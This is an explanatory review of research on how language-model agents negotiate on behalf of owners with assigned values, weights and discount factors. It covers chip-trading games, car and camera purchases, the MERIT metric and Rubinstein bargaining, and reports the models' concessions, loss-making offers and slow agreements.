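On the last turn, the assigned values require B to accept and C to decline. Earlier in the game, B could reasonably decline and hope for a better offer. C could even accept a losing trade if it had good reason to expect to get red chips back on better terms.

The people played 144 games in groups of three. Each received $4 plus whatever they gained from trading, and they earned $12.24 on average. Groups made up entirely of GPT-4o, Gemini or the program then played the same games from the same starting positions.

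People and models played under slightly different conditions. When people drafted a proposal, the screen showed what their chips would be worth if someone accepted it. The models had to calculate this themselves, using a formula in their prompt. When responding to an offer, the models were told exactly how much it would change their wealth.

### How the program chooses its offers

The program is a Bayesian agent. It isn't given the other players' values, so it assigns probabilities to the possible values and revises those probabilities as it gets more information. For each possible offer, it multiplies its own gain by the probability that at least one of the others would accept, and it proposes the offer with the highest result. It assumes that the other players accept any trade that benefits them immediately and decline the rest.

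Suppose A is such a program and initially assigns equal probability to every value between $0.10 and $1.00. If A offers 8 green chips for 10 red ones, a responder gains only if it values a red chip at less than $0.40. The probability of that is 0.30 ÷ 0.90, or one third, for each responder, so the probability that at least one accepts is 1 − (2/3)², or about 56 per cent. The table compares this offer with some others.

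| A's offer | A's gain if accepted | Chance of acceptance | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 green for 10 red | $5.00 | 40% | $1.98 |
| 8 green for 10 red | $4.00 | 56% | $2.22 |
| 10 green for 10 red | $3.00 | 69% | $2.07 |
| 1 green for 1 red | $0.30 | 69% | $0.21 |

A's best offer is 8 green for 10 red, although it will fail 44 per cent of the time. For an agent that cares only about its own gain, frequent rejections can therefore be a sign of good bargaining. The size of the trade also matters, because swapping ten chips for ten is nearly as good as the best offer, while swapping one for one gives up most of the possible gain.

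If both responders decline the best offer, A rules out all values below $0.40 for both of them. Its best next offer is 10 green for 9 red. If B accepts instead, A rules out the values at which B would have declined. The other players also learn from each trade, since they assume A wouldn't propose a trade that costs it money.

The program is a useful comparison because it has the same assigned values as the people and models, but no preference for fairness, agreement or goodwill. It is still an imperfect player, since it evaluates one offer at a time and could misjudge opponents who decline profitable trades to get better ones later. Qian and colleagues built it specifically for this game, and note that the game's fixed values and one-off encounters may exaggerate its advantage.

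### Similar totals, different offers

The researchers measured each group's total gain as a share of the largest total possible without leaving any player worse off. They calculated that maximum using everyone's private values, so players who don't know each other's values can't be expected to reach it.

| Version | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Bayesian program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two colours | 60% | 69% | 42% | 74% |
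| Three colours | 59% | 62% | 42% | 80% |
| Four colours | 54% | 54% | 37% | 73% |

The program had the highest average in every version, but with two colours its lead over people and GPT-4o was not statistically significant. GPT-4o did not differ significantly from people in any version. Gemini did significantly worse than people in the three- and four-colour versions.

Because all three players in a group were of the same kind, a higher total means a higher average gain per player. But the total doesn't show how proposers and responders divided the gains. The next table shows what proposers stood to gain from their offers in the three-colour game and how many chips they offered for each one they requested.

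| Proposer | Average gain, accepted offers | Average gain, rejected offers | Chips given per chip received, accepted offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $1.21 | $1.83 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | $0.44 | $0.35 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $0.33 | $0.53 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian program | $3.17 | $3.39 | 0.94 |

Responders declined many of the program's offers but few of the models'. Human proposers often asked for about as many chips as they gave, and the median accepted offer was one for one in all three versions. In a survey after the game, people said that fairness and cooperation had influenced their decisions. Equal numbers of chips don't guarantee equal gains, but players can compare the numbers without knowing what a trade is worth to someone else.

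The number of chips is also a poor measure of how much a proposer concedes. Giving nearly two chips for one is a good trade if the chip received is worth three times as much as each chip given. The proposer's gain is a better measure. GPT-4o's proposers gained only about a third as much per accepted offer as people did.

GPT-4o's groups nevertheless matched people's totals, so they must have either completed more trades or gained more from each trade as responders. In self-play, an agent that concedes as a proposer benefits from similar concessions when it responds. Qian and colleagues warn that such models could consistently give away too much in adversarial negotiations.

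### Agreeable or mistaken?

Qian and colleagues suggest several reasons why the models conceded so much. Training on cooperative conversations may have rewarded them for avoiding friction. They may have become cautious because their training gave them little feedback on the results of their choices. Or they may have learned to avoid unequal outcomes and offer generous terms to secure agreement. The researchers say that their analysis can't separate the effects of limited reasoning from those of social norms, but some of their data favour one explanation over another.

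Many of the models' offers would have lost the proposer money. In the two-colour game, Gemini lost about 30 cents on average per accepted offer, and at least half of its accepted offers lost money. Its prompt included the instruction "do not propose a trade in which you lose money" and the suggestion that it could avoid trading by asking for more chips than anyone could give.

Pessimism about what others would accept can't explain these loss-making offers. The proposer loses nothing if its offer is rejected, so even an offer that is sure to fail is better than one that loses money. A dislike of being ahead also explains them poorly, because a proposer that loses money on a trade usually ends up behind the responder. Gemini could have been so eager to please that it paid for agreement, but it seems more likely that it miscalculated the value of the trades, because the models had to do the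 arithmetic themselves when proposing.

Gemini's groups still made an overall gain in the two-colour game. Since proposers lost money on average, responders must have gained more than the group's total. The prompt told responders exactly how each trade would affect their wealth, and that line may account for much of the group's gain. Researchers could test whether miscalculation explains the proposers' losses by checking whether the same models also accepted trades with a stated loss. If they often did, miscalculation would be a much weaker explanation.

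GPT-4o's small but positive average gains are harder to interpret, since a proposer that expects frequent rejections might reasonably demand little. But if almost everyone accepts its offers, it should learn to demand more. The models received the history of the game before each decision, so the game records, unlike the averages, could show whether their demands rose after a series of acceptances.

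People's rejected offers would have earned them more than their accepted ones did, as you would expect if they sometimes asked for too much. In the three-colour game, GPT-4o's rejected offers would have earned it slightly less than its accepted ones did, so greed seems an unlikely reason for the rejections. GPT-4o may have misjudged which chips the others wanted. This evidence is weak, however, because its rejected offers were slightly greedier than its accepted ones in the other two versions.

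The researchers also compared each decision with opportunities that arose later. In one example, a player accepted a trade that brought the value of its chips to $10.80, then lacked the chips for a later trade that would have brought it to $11.00. The language models had slightly more of these missed opportunities than the other groups, which is consistent with poor planning. But a sensible decision can also lead to a missed opportunity if an unexpected offer arrives later. The researchers excluded moves that lost money from this analysis because explaining them would have required guessing at the player's motives.

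### Better prompts and smaller models

If the models conceded because they overlooked better trades, asking them to consider more options should help. Qian and colleagues tested this by having each model write three proposals and choose the best, and by reminding it that it could trade more than one chip at a time. The only significant change in either model's results was a fall in Gemini's share of the maximum, from 37 to 33 per cent, in the four-colour game. This makes it less likely that the models simply failed to consider alternatives, but each model judged its own proposals, so it could have made the same mistake twice.

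Two smaller models released in 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a different problem. About 90 per cent of their offers were to swap one chip for another. They rarely proposed trades that would lose them money or gain them much. A wish to please the counterpart is a poor explanation, because such a swap usually gains the counterpart little too. An agent that wanted everyone to benefit would do better to propose larger trades. These models seem to have followed a safe routine that missed most of the possible gains.

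### Later versions of the game

Later research with the same game suggests that at least one of these models could do much better. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash extra instructions and steps to guide it through the task ("prompt scaffolding"). Groups of these agents outperformed human traders, whereas Qian and colleagues had found that the same model did worse than people when given simpler prompts.

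The improvement suggests poor bargaining more than a preference for modest deals, as did the effect of the strategic guidance that Smithline and colleagues added to their prompts. But it doesn't establish why GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro made concessions in the original experiment, because their offers followed a different pattern.

Zhu and colleagues then gave 243 people access to the AI in three roles: an adviser that suggested proposals, a coach that commented on the person's own proposals, and a delegate that traded on the person's behalf. People liked the adviser best (44 per cent, against 19 per cent for the delegate), but only access to the delegate significantly increased the groups' total gains. Proposals written by the AI created more total gain than those written by people, but users of the adviser and coach often changed or ignored the AI's suggestions.

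When some players used the delegate, players trading without it gained 21.6 per cent more. A proposer has to offer something that benefits another player for a trade to go through, so this increase doesn't mean that the agents were generous. The researchers describe the evidence that the people who delegated gained individually as only suggestive. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the agents created gains for the group than that they secured gains for the people they represented.

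*Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reuses the original human data to test how well newer models can imitate people in this and two other types of game. Describing one relevant feature of a person's behaviour made the simulated results more like those of real groups than giving no description. Adding more features brought no clear benefit. Because the aim was to match people, an agent that pursued its assigned values more successfully than people do would count as less accurate. The results therefore can't show whether newer models would come closer to the Bayesian program.

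## Negotiating several terms with assigned weights

A contract for a car or a job has several terms, such as price, delivery date and warranty, and the two sides rarely care about them equally. An owner can tell an agent how much each term matters by assigning it a weight. The agent has to decide which terms to give up and which to hold out for.

Suppose agents A and B have to settle three terms and want opposite things on each. A's prompt assigns the terms weights of 6, 3 and 1, and B's prompt assigns them 1, 3 and 6. An agent that gets everything it wants on a term earns its full weight for that term. If the two settle at the midpoint, each earns half of its own weight.

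| Deal | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Split every term | 3 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 5 | 0.5 + 1.5 + 3 = 5 |
| Each takes its most valued term, and they split the middle one | 6 + 1.5 + 0 = 7.5 | 0 + 1.5 + 6 = 7.5 |

Agents that ignore their weights and split every term evenly each lose 2.5, a third of what they could have had. If they know each other's weights, a preference for equal gains can't explain the loss, because the better deal would also give them equal gains.

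If a reassignment test gave B the same weights as A, B should hold out for the first term, which it was willing to give up before.

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) has two agents, a hiring manager and a job candidate, negotiate over terms such as salary and vacation days. The negotiation is designed to give them opportunities to trade one term for another, which negotiators call "logrolling". Each agent sees only its own payoffs, so the two have to find out from the conversation which trades would help both.

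### Early tests with payoff tables

*Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) tested 2023 models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. In one game, a landlord and a tenant negotiate a rental agreement. Each agent has a private payoff table listing the possible values for each term, the points each value is worth and the importance of the term. The agents have ten rounds, and if they fail to agree on any term, both get zero. The researchers used only one or two terms because some models couldn't finish games with more.

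In self-play with two terms of different importance to each side, agents that reached a deal averaged 0.45 to 0.56 of their maximum payoff, depending on the model. Splitting both terms evenly gives 0.5, so the agents gained almost nothing from their different weights.

Some games had a single term on which both agents wanted the same thing. GPT-4 agents that reached a deal got 0.99 of the maximum, but GPT-3.5 agents got 0.78 and Claude 2 agents 0.61. An agent could serve both sides by asking for its own favourite value, so neither greed nor generosity explains the lower scores. The agents may have misread their tables or assumed that negotiation requires compromise, as Bianchi and colleagues suspected of GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues concluded that games with room for cooperation were the hardest for the models.

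They also measured what they call faithfulness. Before each message, the agent privately notes which offers it would accept. If it then makes an offer that is worse for itself than any of these, this counts as a lapse in internal faithfulness. The agent also notes what it thinks the other side would accept, and offering the other side more than that counts as a lapse in external faithfulness. They also checked whether agents followed instructions about word limits and format.

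These measures don't show whether an agent follows its assigned utility function. For example, a landlord's agent might misread its utility table, note that it would accept a rent of $500, and then offer $500. The offer would match the note even though the note misstates what the landlord would accept.

GPT-4 scored highest on faithfulness and always followed the length and format instructions, but it reached a deal in only 28 per cent of its self-play games. Claude 2 broke the word limits in over 90 per cent of its notes and messages, yet reached a deal in 61 per cent of its games. GPT-4 tended to move towards a middle price in ever smaller steps without reaching it. Its agreement rate rose by almost 50 per cent when the researchers displayed the round number, as they did in the main experiments.

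### Buying a car

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), from the business software company Salesforce, uses a more complex negotiation. A buyer and a seller negotiate ten terms of a car purchase: price, delivery time, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, service and accessories. An agent's utility is a weighted sum of the contract's features.

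Every trial used new, randomly drawn weights. The buyer's weight for price was always negative and the seller's always positive. For a choice such as the model of car, each agent's favourite option had a positive weight and the others had negative weights. The researchers rescaled each agent's results so that 0 was its reservation value and 1 its ideal contract.

The agent's reservation value equals the value of the worst contract within its permitted ranges, so practically any permitted deal is better than none. Dominated acceptance is therefore almost impossible in this test, and both sides lose if the negotiation fails.

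The agents didn't see their numerical weights. Their prompts sorted the features into "critical", "important" and "flexible" and gave the preferred direction or option for each. The prompts also told agents to trade flexible items for critical ones and not to give away anything they wanted without getting something back.

In the main experiment, both agents ran on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and the researchers repeated the tests with DeepSeek-R1. Depending on the condition, neither agent, only the buyer, only the seller or both received a list of the other side's preferences, sorted into the same three groups. The list came with advice to use the other side's critical items as leverage and offer just enough for it to accept. Each condition had 100 trials.

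| Who was informed | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing the buyer made little difference to either side. Informing the seller raised the buyer's utility by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The seller's loss could be due to chance, but the buyer's gain is over three times its standard error and was almost identical (0.070) with DeepSeek-R1. A seller that exploited the information would have raised its own utility and lowered the buyer's.

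The utilities in the table must be averages over completed deals, because their standard errors are too small for the averages to include a zero for each failed negotiation. If failures are counted as zero, informing the seller lowers the seller's average from 0.39 to 0.31 and barely changes the buyer's, from 0.57 to 0.56. The extra failures may be due to chance, though, since they didn't recur with DeepSeek-R1.

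Buyers did better than sellers in every condition, but part of this gap comes from the scoring. Buyers can pay between $20,000 and $45,000, while sellers can accept between $25,000 and $55,000, and the researchers scored each agent against its own range. Because both sides must accept the price, a buyer can get at most 80 per cent of the way from its worst price to its best, at $25,000, while a seller can get at most 67 per cent of the way, at $45,000.

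The choices between options are better evidence that sellers conceded too much. When the two agents preferred different options for the model, interior, warranty or service, they settled on the buyer's choice in 63 to 91 per cent of cases. Sellers that conceded on the model or interior got an average price less than $1,000 different from that of sellers that didn't. They could have been compensated through another term, such as the down payment, but their low overall utility suggests that they usually weren't.

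### Knowing a preference and acting on it

An informed agent might fail to benefit because it overlooks the information or because it doesn't use it well. To distinguish between these explanations, Cosentino and colleagues compared the agents' private reasoning with how their offers changed.

A language model extracted every statement about what the other side wanted. A statement counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five most heavily weighted features and gave the right direction. Informed buyers were right more than 70 per cent of the time by the middle of the negotiation, while sellers' accuracy rose more slowly. In one trial, the buyer correctly wrote before the first offer that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and annual service. It added that the seller cared little about the trade-in value or down payment, so the buyer could push on those.

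Informed agents had the preferences listed in their prompts, so their accuracy shows that they read the list and used it in their reasoning, but not that they can infer preferences from a conversation. Uninformed agents had to infer them, and were less accurate but still better than chance.

Qwen3 sellers made offers that leaned towards what they believed the buyer wanted, while Qwen3 buyers made offers that leaned away from what they believed the seller wanted. DeepSeek-R1 agents leaned towards what they believed the other side wanted in both roles.

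Accommodating the other side can be good bargaining if the agent gets something in return, so the researchers calculated two scores for each change of offer:

Concession = total movement towards what the agent believes the other side wants

Own gain = average movement in the agent's favour on its own most heavily weighted features

In an invented example, a seller believes the buyer wants fast delivery. It shortens the delivery time by 0.3 of the permitted range, raises the price by 0.2 of its range, and leaves the trade-in value unchanged. The seller's two top priorities are a high price and a low trade-in value. Its concession is 0.3, and its gain, averaged over those two priorities, is (0.2 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.1. If it had shortened the delivery time without raising the price, its gain would have been zero.

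On turns when agents made a concession, their own gain was typically near zero or negative. The gain was lowest for whichever side, buyer or seller, was the only one with the information. Cosentino and colleagues conclude that the agents know what the other side wants but fail to use that knowledge to form a strategy over several turns.

The own-gain score can miss a successful exchange because it measures only the change in one agent's offer. If a seller shortens the delivery time and the buyer then raises its price, the seller has got something in return for its concession, but its own gain on that turn is still zero. Conceding on price also lowers a seller's own gain whenever price is among its top priorities, and some price concessions are normal in any negotiation. The final utilities therefore give more convincing evidence that the informed side failed to benefit than the turn-by-turn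 scores do.

The Qwen3 agents made some use of information about preferences to find better deals for the pair. In a second batch of trials, informing both sides reduced the average distance from the nearest Pareto efficient deal from 0.084 to 0.053, on a scale where each agent's utility runs from 0 to 1. For comparison, splitting everything in the three-term example leaves the agents about 0.35 away. The informed side, however, didn't reliably take more of the gain. In the goods markets of Erdogan and colleagues, by contrast, some newer models used exact values to bargain harder.

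Poor bargaining explains much of this. A tendency to please the other side would also fit the sellers' behaviour, but not that of the Qwen3 buyers, which ran on the same model and held back what they thought the seller wanted. The difference may come from training text in which salespeople accommodate customers. The prompt may also have encouraged concessions, because it told both agents that making a deal was important and that they should seriously consider offers that seemed reasonable.

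### The pull of the opening offer

If agents act on their weights, a buyer with a high weight on price should pay less and give up more on other terms. Cosentino and colleagues looked for this in 123 trials of agents negotiating over a sedan. The final price was only weakly related to either agent's weight for price, but strongly related to the first price either of them proposed.

The three groups in the prompt probably weakened the first relationship. Agents with weights of 0.35 and 0.55 for a feature would both read that it was "important", so they had no reason to act differently. But agents told price was critical should still have got visibly better prices than agents told it was flexible.

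The second relationship is a correlation, so something else might have influenced both prices. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) changed the opening price directly in negotiations over a camera. When the seller opened at $520 instead of $550, the average final price fell by $12.50 with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the buyer, $14.80 with Gemini 1.0 Pro and $5.40 with Gemini 1.5 Flash. When the buyer named the first price, the two Pro models paid even less, but Flash paid slightly more.

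Psychologists call this effect anchoring, and it also occurs in people. It can be reasonable when a buyer doesn't know the seller's cost, since a high opening price may indicate a high cost. But if the opening price largely determines the result, changing the agent's assigned weights will have little effect on the deals it makes for its owner.

### Requiring agents to state an exchange

If the agents were conceding without thinking about what to ask for in return, reminding them to think about it should help. Cosentino and colleagues required both agents to write a plan before each offer, naming a feature to concede, a feature to demand in return and the package combining them.

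| Condition | Distance from efficient deal, Qwen3 | No deal, Qwen3 | Distance from efficient deal, DeepSeek-R1 | No deal, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither informed, no plan | 0.084 | 5% | 0.109 | 8% |
| Neither informed, plan | 0.095 | 5% | 0.120 | 7% |
| Both informed, no plan | 0.053 | 13% | 0.074 | 11% |
| Both informed, plan | 0.058 | 20% | 0.066 | 13% |

The plans had no clear effect on efficiency with either model. The researchers emphasise that informed Qwen3 agents reached fewer deals with a plan, but this may be chance, since failure rates also varied between experiments under the same conditions. Uninformed Qwen3 agents without a plan failed to agree in 13 per cent of trials in the first experiment and 5 per cent in this one.

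In one negotiation, the buyer and seller each made a sensible proposal, but the two did not fit together. The buyer offered a down payment of 15 per cent in exchange for a trade-in allowance of $7,000. The seller said it could include the accessories but wanted the allowance back at $5,000, which undid the exchange the buyer had proposed.

Cosentino and colleagues infer that the agents can state a trade but can't coordinate trades over several turns. The lack of numerical weights in the prompt may also be part of the problem. An agent told only that the down payment is "flexible" and the trade-in value "important" can't calculate whether five percentage points of down payment are worth $2,000 of trade-in value. Repeating the experiment with numerical weights would show how much of the inefficiency comes from agents misjudging what each term is worth.

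*From Chats to Markets* (2026) suggests that newer models still miss available gains. It tested models on 160 negotiation tasks and counted how often they reached deals on or near the Pareto frontier, where neither side can do better without the other doing worse. A Claude model did so 21.2 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 14.5 per cent. Both reached deals that were also fairly even only about 8 per cent of the time, but an agent told to pursue its own gain has no reason to seek an even deal.

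### Is profit the right thing to assign?

Oh and colleagues object that profit alone doesn't capture what people want from a negotiation. A buyer may prefer a particular camera to a bargain on a different one, and an agent that maximised savings would then score well on profit but disappoint that buyer.

They tested buyers in AgoraBench, a benchmark that covers nine kinds of product and nine market settings, including a monopoly, payment by instalments and a seller with a bad reputation. They scored the results with a measure called MERIT:

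MERIT = 1.0139 × consumer surplus + 0.8812 × negotiation power + 1.1049 × acquisition ratio

Consumer surplus is the difference between the buyer's maximum price and the price paid, as a fraction of the difference between that maximum and the seller's cost. Negotiation power uses the same formula with the seller's opening price in place of the buyer's maximum. The acquisition ratio measures how similar the product is to the one the buyer wanted by comparing their descriptions numerically. It is 1 for the desired product itself. A failed negotiation scores zero.

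The researchers fitted the weights to a survey with 180 responses, in which people compared pairs of negotiations and chose the better one for the buyer. Under the fitted weights, a higher score means a negotiation is more likely to be chosen. MERIT scored 0.80 at separating the preferred negotiations from the others, and a profit-based measure scored 0.68. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

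In one of the benchmark's scenarios, a buyer with a budget of $550 wants a DSLR camera. The DSLR costs the seller $500, and the asking price is $750. A digital camera costs the seller $400, and the asking price is $550. Suppose the buyer can get the DSLR for $530 or the digital camera for $450.

| Purchase | Left from budget | Consumer surplus | Negotiation power | Acquisition ratio | MERIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
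| DSLR at $530 | $20 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 2.29 |
| Digital camera at $450 | $100 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.12 |

The digital camera scores higher when only the money saved counts, while the DSLR scores higher under MERIT. The survey is good evidence that savings are a poor summary of what buyers want. But an agent can follow its utility function even when the owner has chosen a poor one. An agent that is assigned savings and buys the digital camera has done what it was told, though the owner should have written a better function. The agent is at fault if it buys the digital camera when the owner has assigned a higher value to the DSLR.

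MERIT can be a poor utility function to assign. Suppose a buyer would pay at most $500 for a camera that costs the seller $400, and the seller opens at $550. If the buyer pays $520 for the camera it wanted, the formula gives −0.2 for consumer surplus, 0.2 for negotiation power and 1 for the acquisition ratio, for a weighted total of 1.08. No deal scores zero, so the buyer scores higher by overpaying than by walking away. The benchmark avoids this by separately telling buyers not to exceed their budgets. Negotiation power also depends on the seller's opening price, so the same camera at the same final price scores higher if the seller started higher. People may enjoy a large discount, but an owner may not want an agent to spend money on that enjoyment.

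Oh and colleagues also provide some evidence on whether agents act on the utility functions they are given. They put the MERIT formula into buyers' prompts as a private reward function. In negotiations over one product with a DeepSeek-V3.2 seller, the average score of six newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rose from 1.58 to 1.75. Their deal rate stayed at about 96 per cent, so they must have got better terms. In its reasoning, a Gemini 1.5 Pro buyer estimated the seller's cost and used that estimate to calculate its consumer surplus and negotiation power.

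The formula may not explain all of the improvement, because the same prompt also told buyers to consider several negotiation paths and to assume that the seller's cost was as low as realistically possible. That advice would help a buyer with almost any goal. Researchers could isolate the effect of the assigned function by keeping the advice and changing only the weights. With the acquisition ratio's weight set to zero, the digital camera at $450 scores 1.26 and the DSLR at $530 scores 1.18, so a buyer that follows the formula should switch to the digital camera.

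## Haggling over one price with assigned costs, values and patience

When a buyer and a seller negotiate only over price, neither can concede on one term in return for another. But a researcher can make delay reduce the agents' payoffs. Each agent then has an assigned limit price and an assigned level of patience to act on.

Suppose an item costs the seller c and is worth v to the buyer, as in Erdogan and colleagues' price game. The two take turns, with one naming a price and the other accepting it or naming a different price in the next round. Each round of delay multiplies an agent's gain by that agent's discount factor, the measure of patience that Cook and colleagues inferred from the job-search task. With a discount factor of 0.9, a gain of $100 shrinks to $90 after one round of delay and $81 after two. With a discount factor of 0.4, the same $100 shrinks to $40 and then $16.

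### Why patience is worth money

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out how two fully rational players would play this game if there were no deadline and each knew the other's limit and discount factor. Call the first proposer's discount factor d1 and the responder's d2. Let x be the share of the surplus that the first player gets when it proposes, and y the share that the second player gets when it proposes. A responder accepts any offer that is at least as good as waiting a round and making its own, so a proposer offers exactly that much:

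1 − x = d2 × y

1 − y = d1 × x

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

x = (1 − d2) ÷ (1 − d1 × d2)

If d1 is 0.9 and d2 is 0.8, the first proposer gets 0.2 ÷ 0.28, or about 71 per cent, of the surplus. If the seller's cost is $1,000 and the buyer's value is $2,000, a seller who goes first should ask for $1,714, and the buyer should accept at once. If the buyer refused, it could get about 36 per cent of the surplus in the next round, but the delay would reduce the value of that share to about 29 per cent, which is what the seller is offering now.

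If the players swap discount factors, the seller's share drops to 36 per cent and the price to $1,357. A researcher can therefore run a reassignment test on patience alone. When both players have the same discount factor d, the formula simplifies to 1 ÷ (1 + d), as *Information Bargaining* (2025) notes. At d = 0.9 the share is 53 per cent, so two patient players should settle near an even split even if neither cares about equality.

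Patience seems to help buyers in real haggling, as predicted. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites a study of over 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient buyers got lower prices.

### Patience inferred from prices

Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, compared Rubinstein's prediction with the prices that two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra agreed on. They described the agents as patient or busy instead of assigning discount factors, and then calculated which discount factor would explain the price.

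Both agents knew the cost and the value, and the seller always made the first offer. The researchers kept the cost at $1,000 and raised the buyer's value from $1,000 to $2,900, though their introduction describes this the other way round. According to the formula, the seller's share shouldn't depend on the size of the surplus. The share stayed roughly constant once the buyer's value reached $2,000, and the researchers used that range for their estimates.

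| Prompt | Seller's average share | Price if c is $1,000 and v is $2,000 | Implied discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents busy | 78% | $1,780 | 0.28 |
| Both agents patient | 63% | $1,630 | 0.59 |

The busy prompt told each agent that it wanted to close the deal quickly, even at a slightly worse price. This moved the price in the direction the formula predicts, by 15 per cent of the surplus. But some of the difference may come from other instructions that only the patient prompt included, such as to keep negotiating after an acceptable offer and to treat the other side's limit as a target.

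The figure of 0.59 is odd for an agent told to be patient. Nothing in its prompt penalized delay, so it had no reason to value a deal in the next round at only 59 per cent of the same deal now. If the figure describes the model at all, it describes an impatience that the model already had and nobody assigned. The figure also assumes that the agents otherwise bargain as Rubinstein's players do.

A high opening price could produce the same result without any impatience. The sellers in the published transcripts open at $2,000 even when the item is worth only $1,100 to the buyer, and opening prices were closely related to final prices in the car and camera negotiations. When both agents were busy but the seller no longer knew the buyer's value, the seller's share fell from 78 per cent to about half, although the wording about patience was the same. Rubinstein's formula doesn't cover this case,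 because it applies only when both sides have full information. A seller that knows the buyer's limit can set its first offer to match, and this may explain more of the 78 per cent than impatience does.

Making only one agent busy would be a better test. If the two estimates are right, the seller should get about 86 per cent when only the buyer is busy and 49 per cent when only the seller is.

Deng and colleagues also ran 1,000 negotiations in which neither agent knew the other's limit. The agents traded about 92 per cent of the time when the item was worth more to the buyer than it cost the seller, and about 5 per cent of the time when it was worth less, so that no price could suit both.

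In one such lapse, a buyer correctly stated its limit of $1,100 and then accepted $1,200, saying this was "close to my maximum acceptable price". The prompt had said that the limit was absolute and that getting close was not enough. The researchers had added those sentences because agents in earlier trials often compromised on their limits.

### Patience assigned as a number

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, put the discount factors into the prompt. Their agents negotiate a supply contract that sets a quantity and a total payment. The seller's cost is $30 per unit, and the buyer resells at $60 but faces uncertain demand. Demand averages 80 units for a "high-type" buyer and 40 for a "low-type" one. Only the buyer knows its type, and the seller initially treats the two as equally likely.

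The buyer and seller together profit most when a high-type buyer orders 80 units or a low-type buyer orders 40. Once they agree on that quantity, the payment only divides the surplus, as a price would. For example, a high-type buyer that orders 80 units expects to sell about 76, for revenue of roughly $4,560. The units cost the seller $2,400, which leaves about $2,160 to divide.

Each prompt contains both sides' profit formulas and discount factors. It tells the agent to maximise its own discounted profit and not to accept a contract with a negative profit. The agents have ten rounds to agree, and both get nothing if they fail.

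The main experiment had 16 conditions, which varied the buyer's type, who proposed first, and which of four pairs of discount factors applied. Each of nine models played each condition 15 times against a copy of itself, for 2,160 negotiations. The models came in three tiers: flagship (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max), mid-tier (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-32B) and baseline (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-14B). Further experiments brought the total to 9,840 negotiations.

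Because the buyer has private information, Rubinstein's formula isn't enough to predict the outcome. Liang and Xu used a "perfect Bayesian equilibrium", in which each player always makes its best move given its beliefs and revises those beliefs sensibly after each move by the other. They took it from a 2015 supply-chain model by Qi Feng, Guoming Lai and Lauren Lu and extended it to cases where the buyer goes first. In this equilibrium, when the buyer opens, the two sides agree immediately. When the seller opens, a high-type buyer accepts the offer, while a low-type buyer makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in round two. Agreement takes 1.25 rounds on average.

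| | Reached a deal | Average rounds | Share of possible gains, ignoring delay | Share of possible gains, after discounting | Deals that lost one side money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| All models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% | 6.5% |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | – |

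### Good contracts, signed too late

Liang and Xu conclude that more capable models create more value, and the figures that ignore delay support this. They treat the discounted figures as a stress test, since a round between two language models takes only seconds. But the agents were instructed to maximise discounted profit, so the discounted figures are the right ones for judging whether they acted on the utility functions they were given. On that measure the flagship models did no better than the baseline ones, because they found better contracts but lost the advantage by taking longer. Qwen3-Max negotiated most slowly, at 3.75 rounds, and kept 50.8 per cent of the possible gains after discounting, the least of any model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a baseline model, kept 79.3 per cent.

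The agents bargained for fewer rounds when delay reduced the gains from a deal more, but the difference was much too small. They took 3.39 rounds on average when both discount factors were 0.9 and 2.63 when the buyer's factor was 0.4. In a separate experiment that removed discounting from the prompt, they took 4.02. A buyer with a factor of 0.4 loses 60 per cent of its gain with each round, so it should reject an offer only if it expects to gain at least two and a half times as much in the next round.

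When Liang and Xu raised GPT-5.2's reasoning effort from low to high, the average negotiation shortened from 2.95 to 2.53 rounds and the discounted gains rose from 70.7 to 78.5 per cent. The quality of the contracts and the division of the surplus did not change significantly. The delay is therefore more likely to come from difficulty in working out when to stop than from a preference for long negotiations.

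### Contracts worse than no deal

Capability made the clearest difference to dominated acceptances, which are counted in the last column of the table. Of the 138 deals that lost one side money, 97 per cent involved a baseline model. The rate was 36.2 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 20.0 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B, but 2.9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only baseline model trained to reason before answering. Qwen3-32B's rate was 1.7 per cent, and the other five models had none. Reasoning may protect models from such deals, but the two worst models are also the oldest, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of age. Raising GPT-5.2's reasoning effort couldn't show whether reasoning helps either, because the model already had no such deals.

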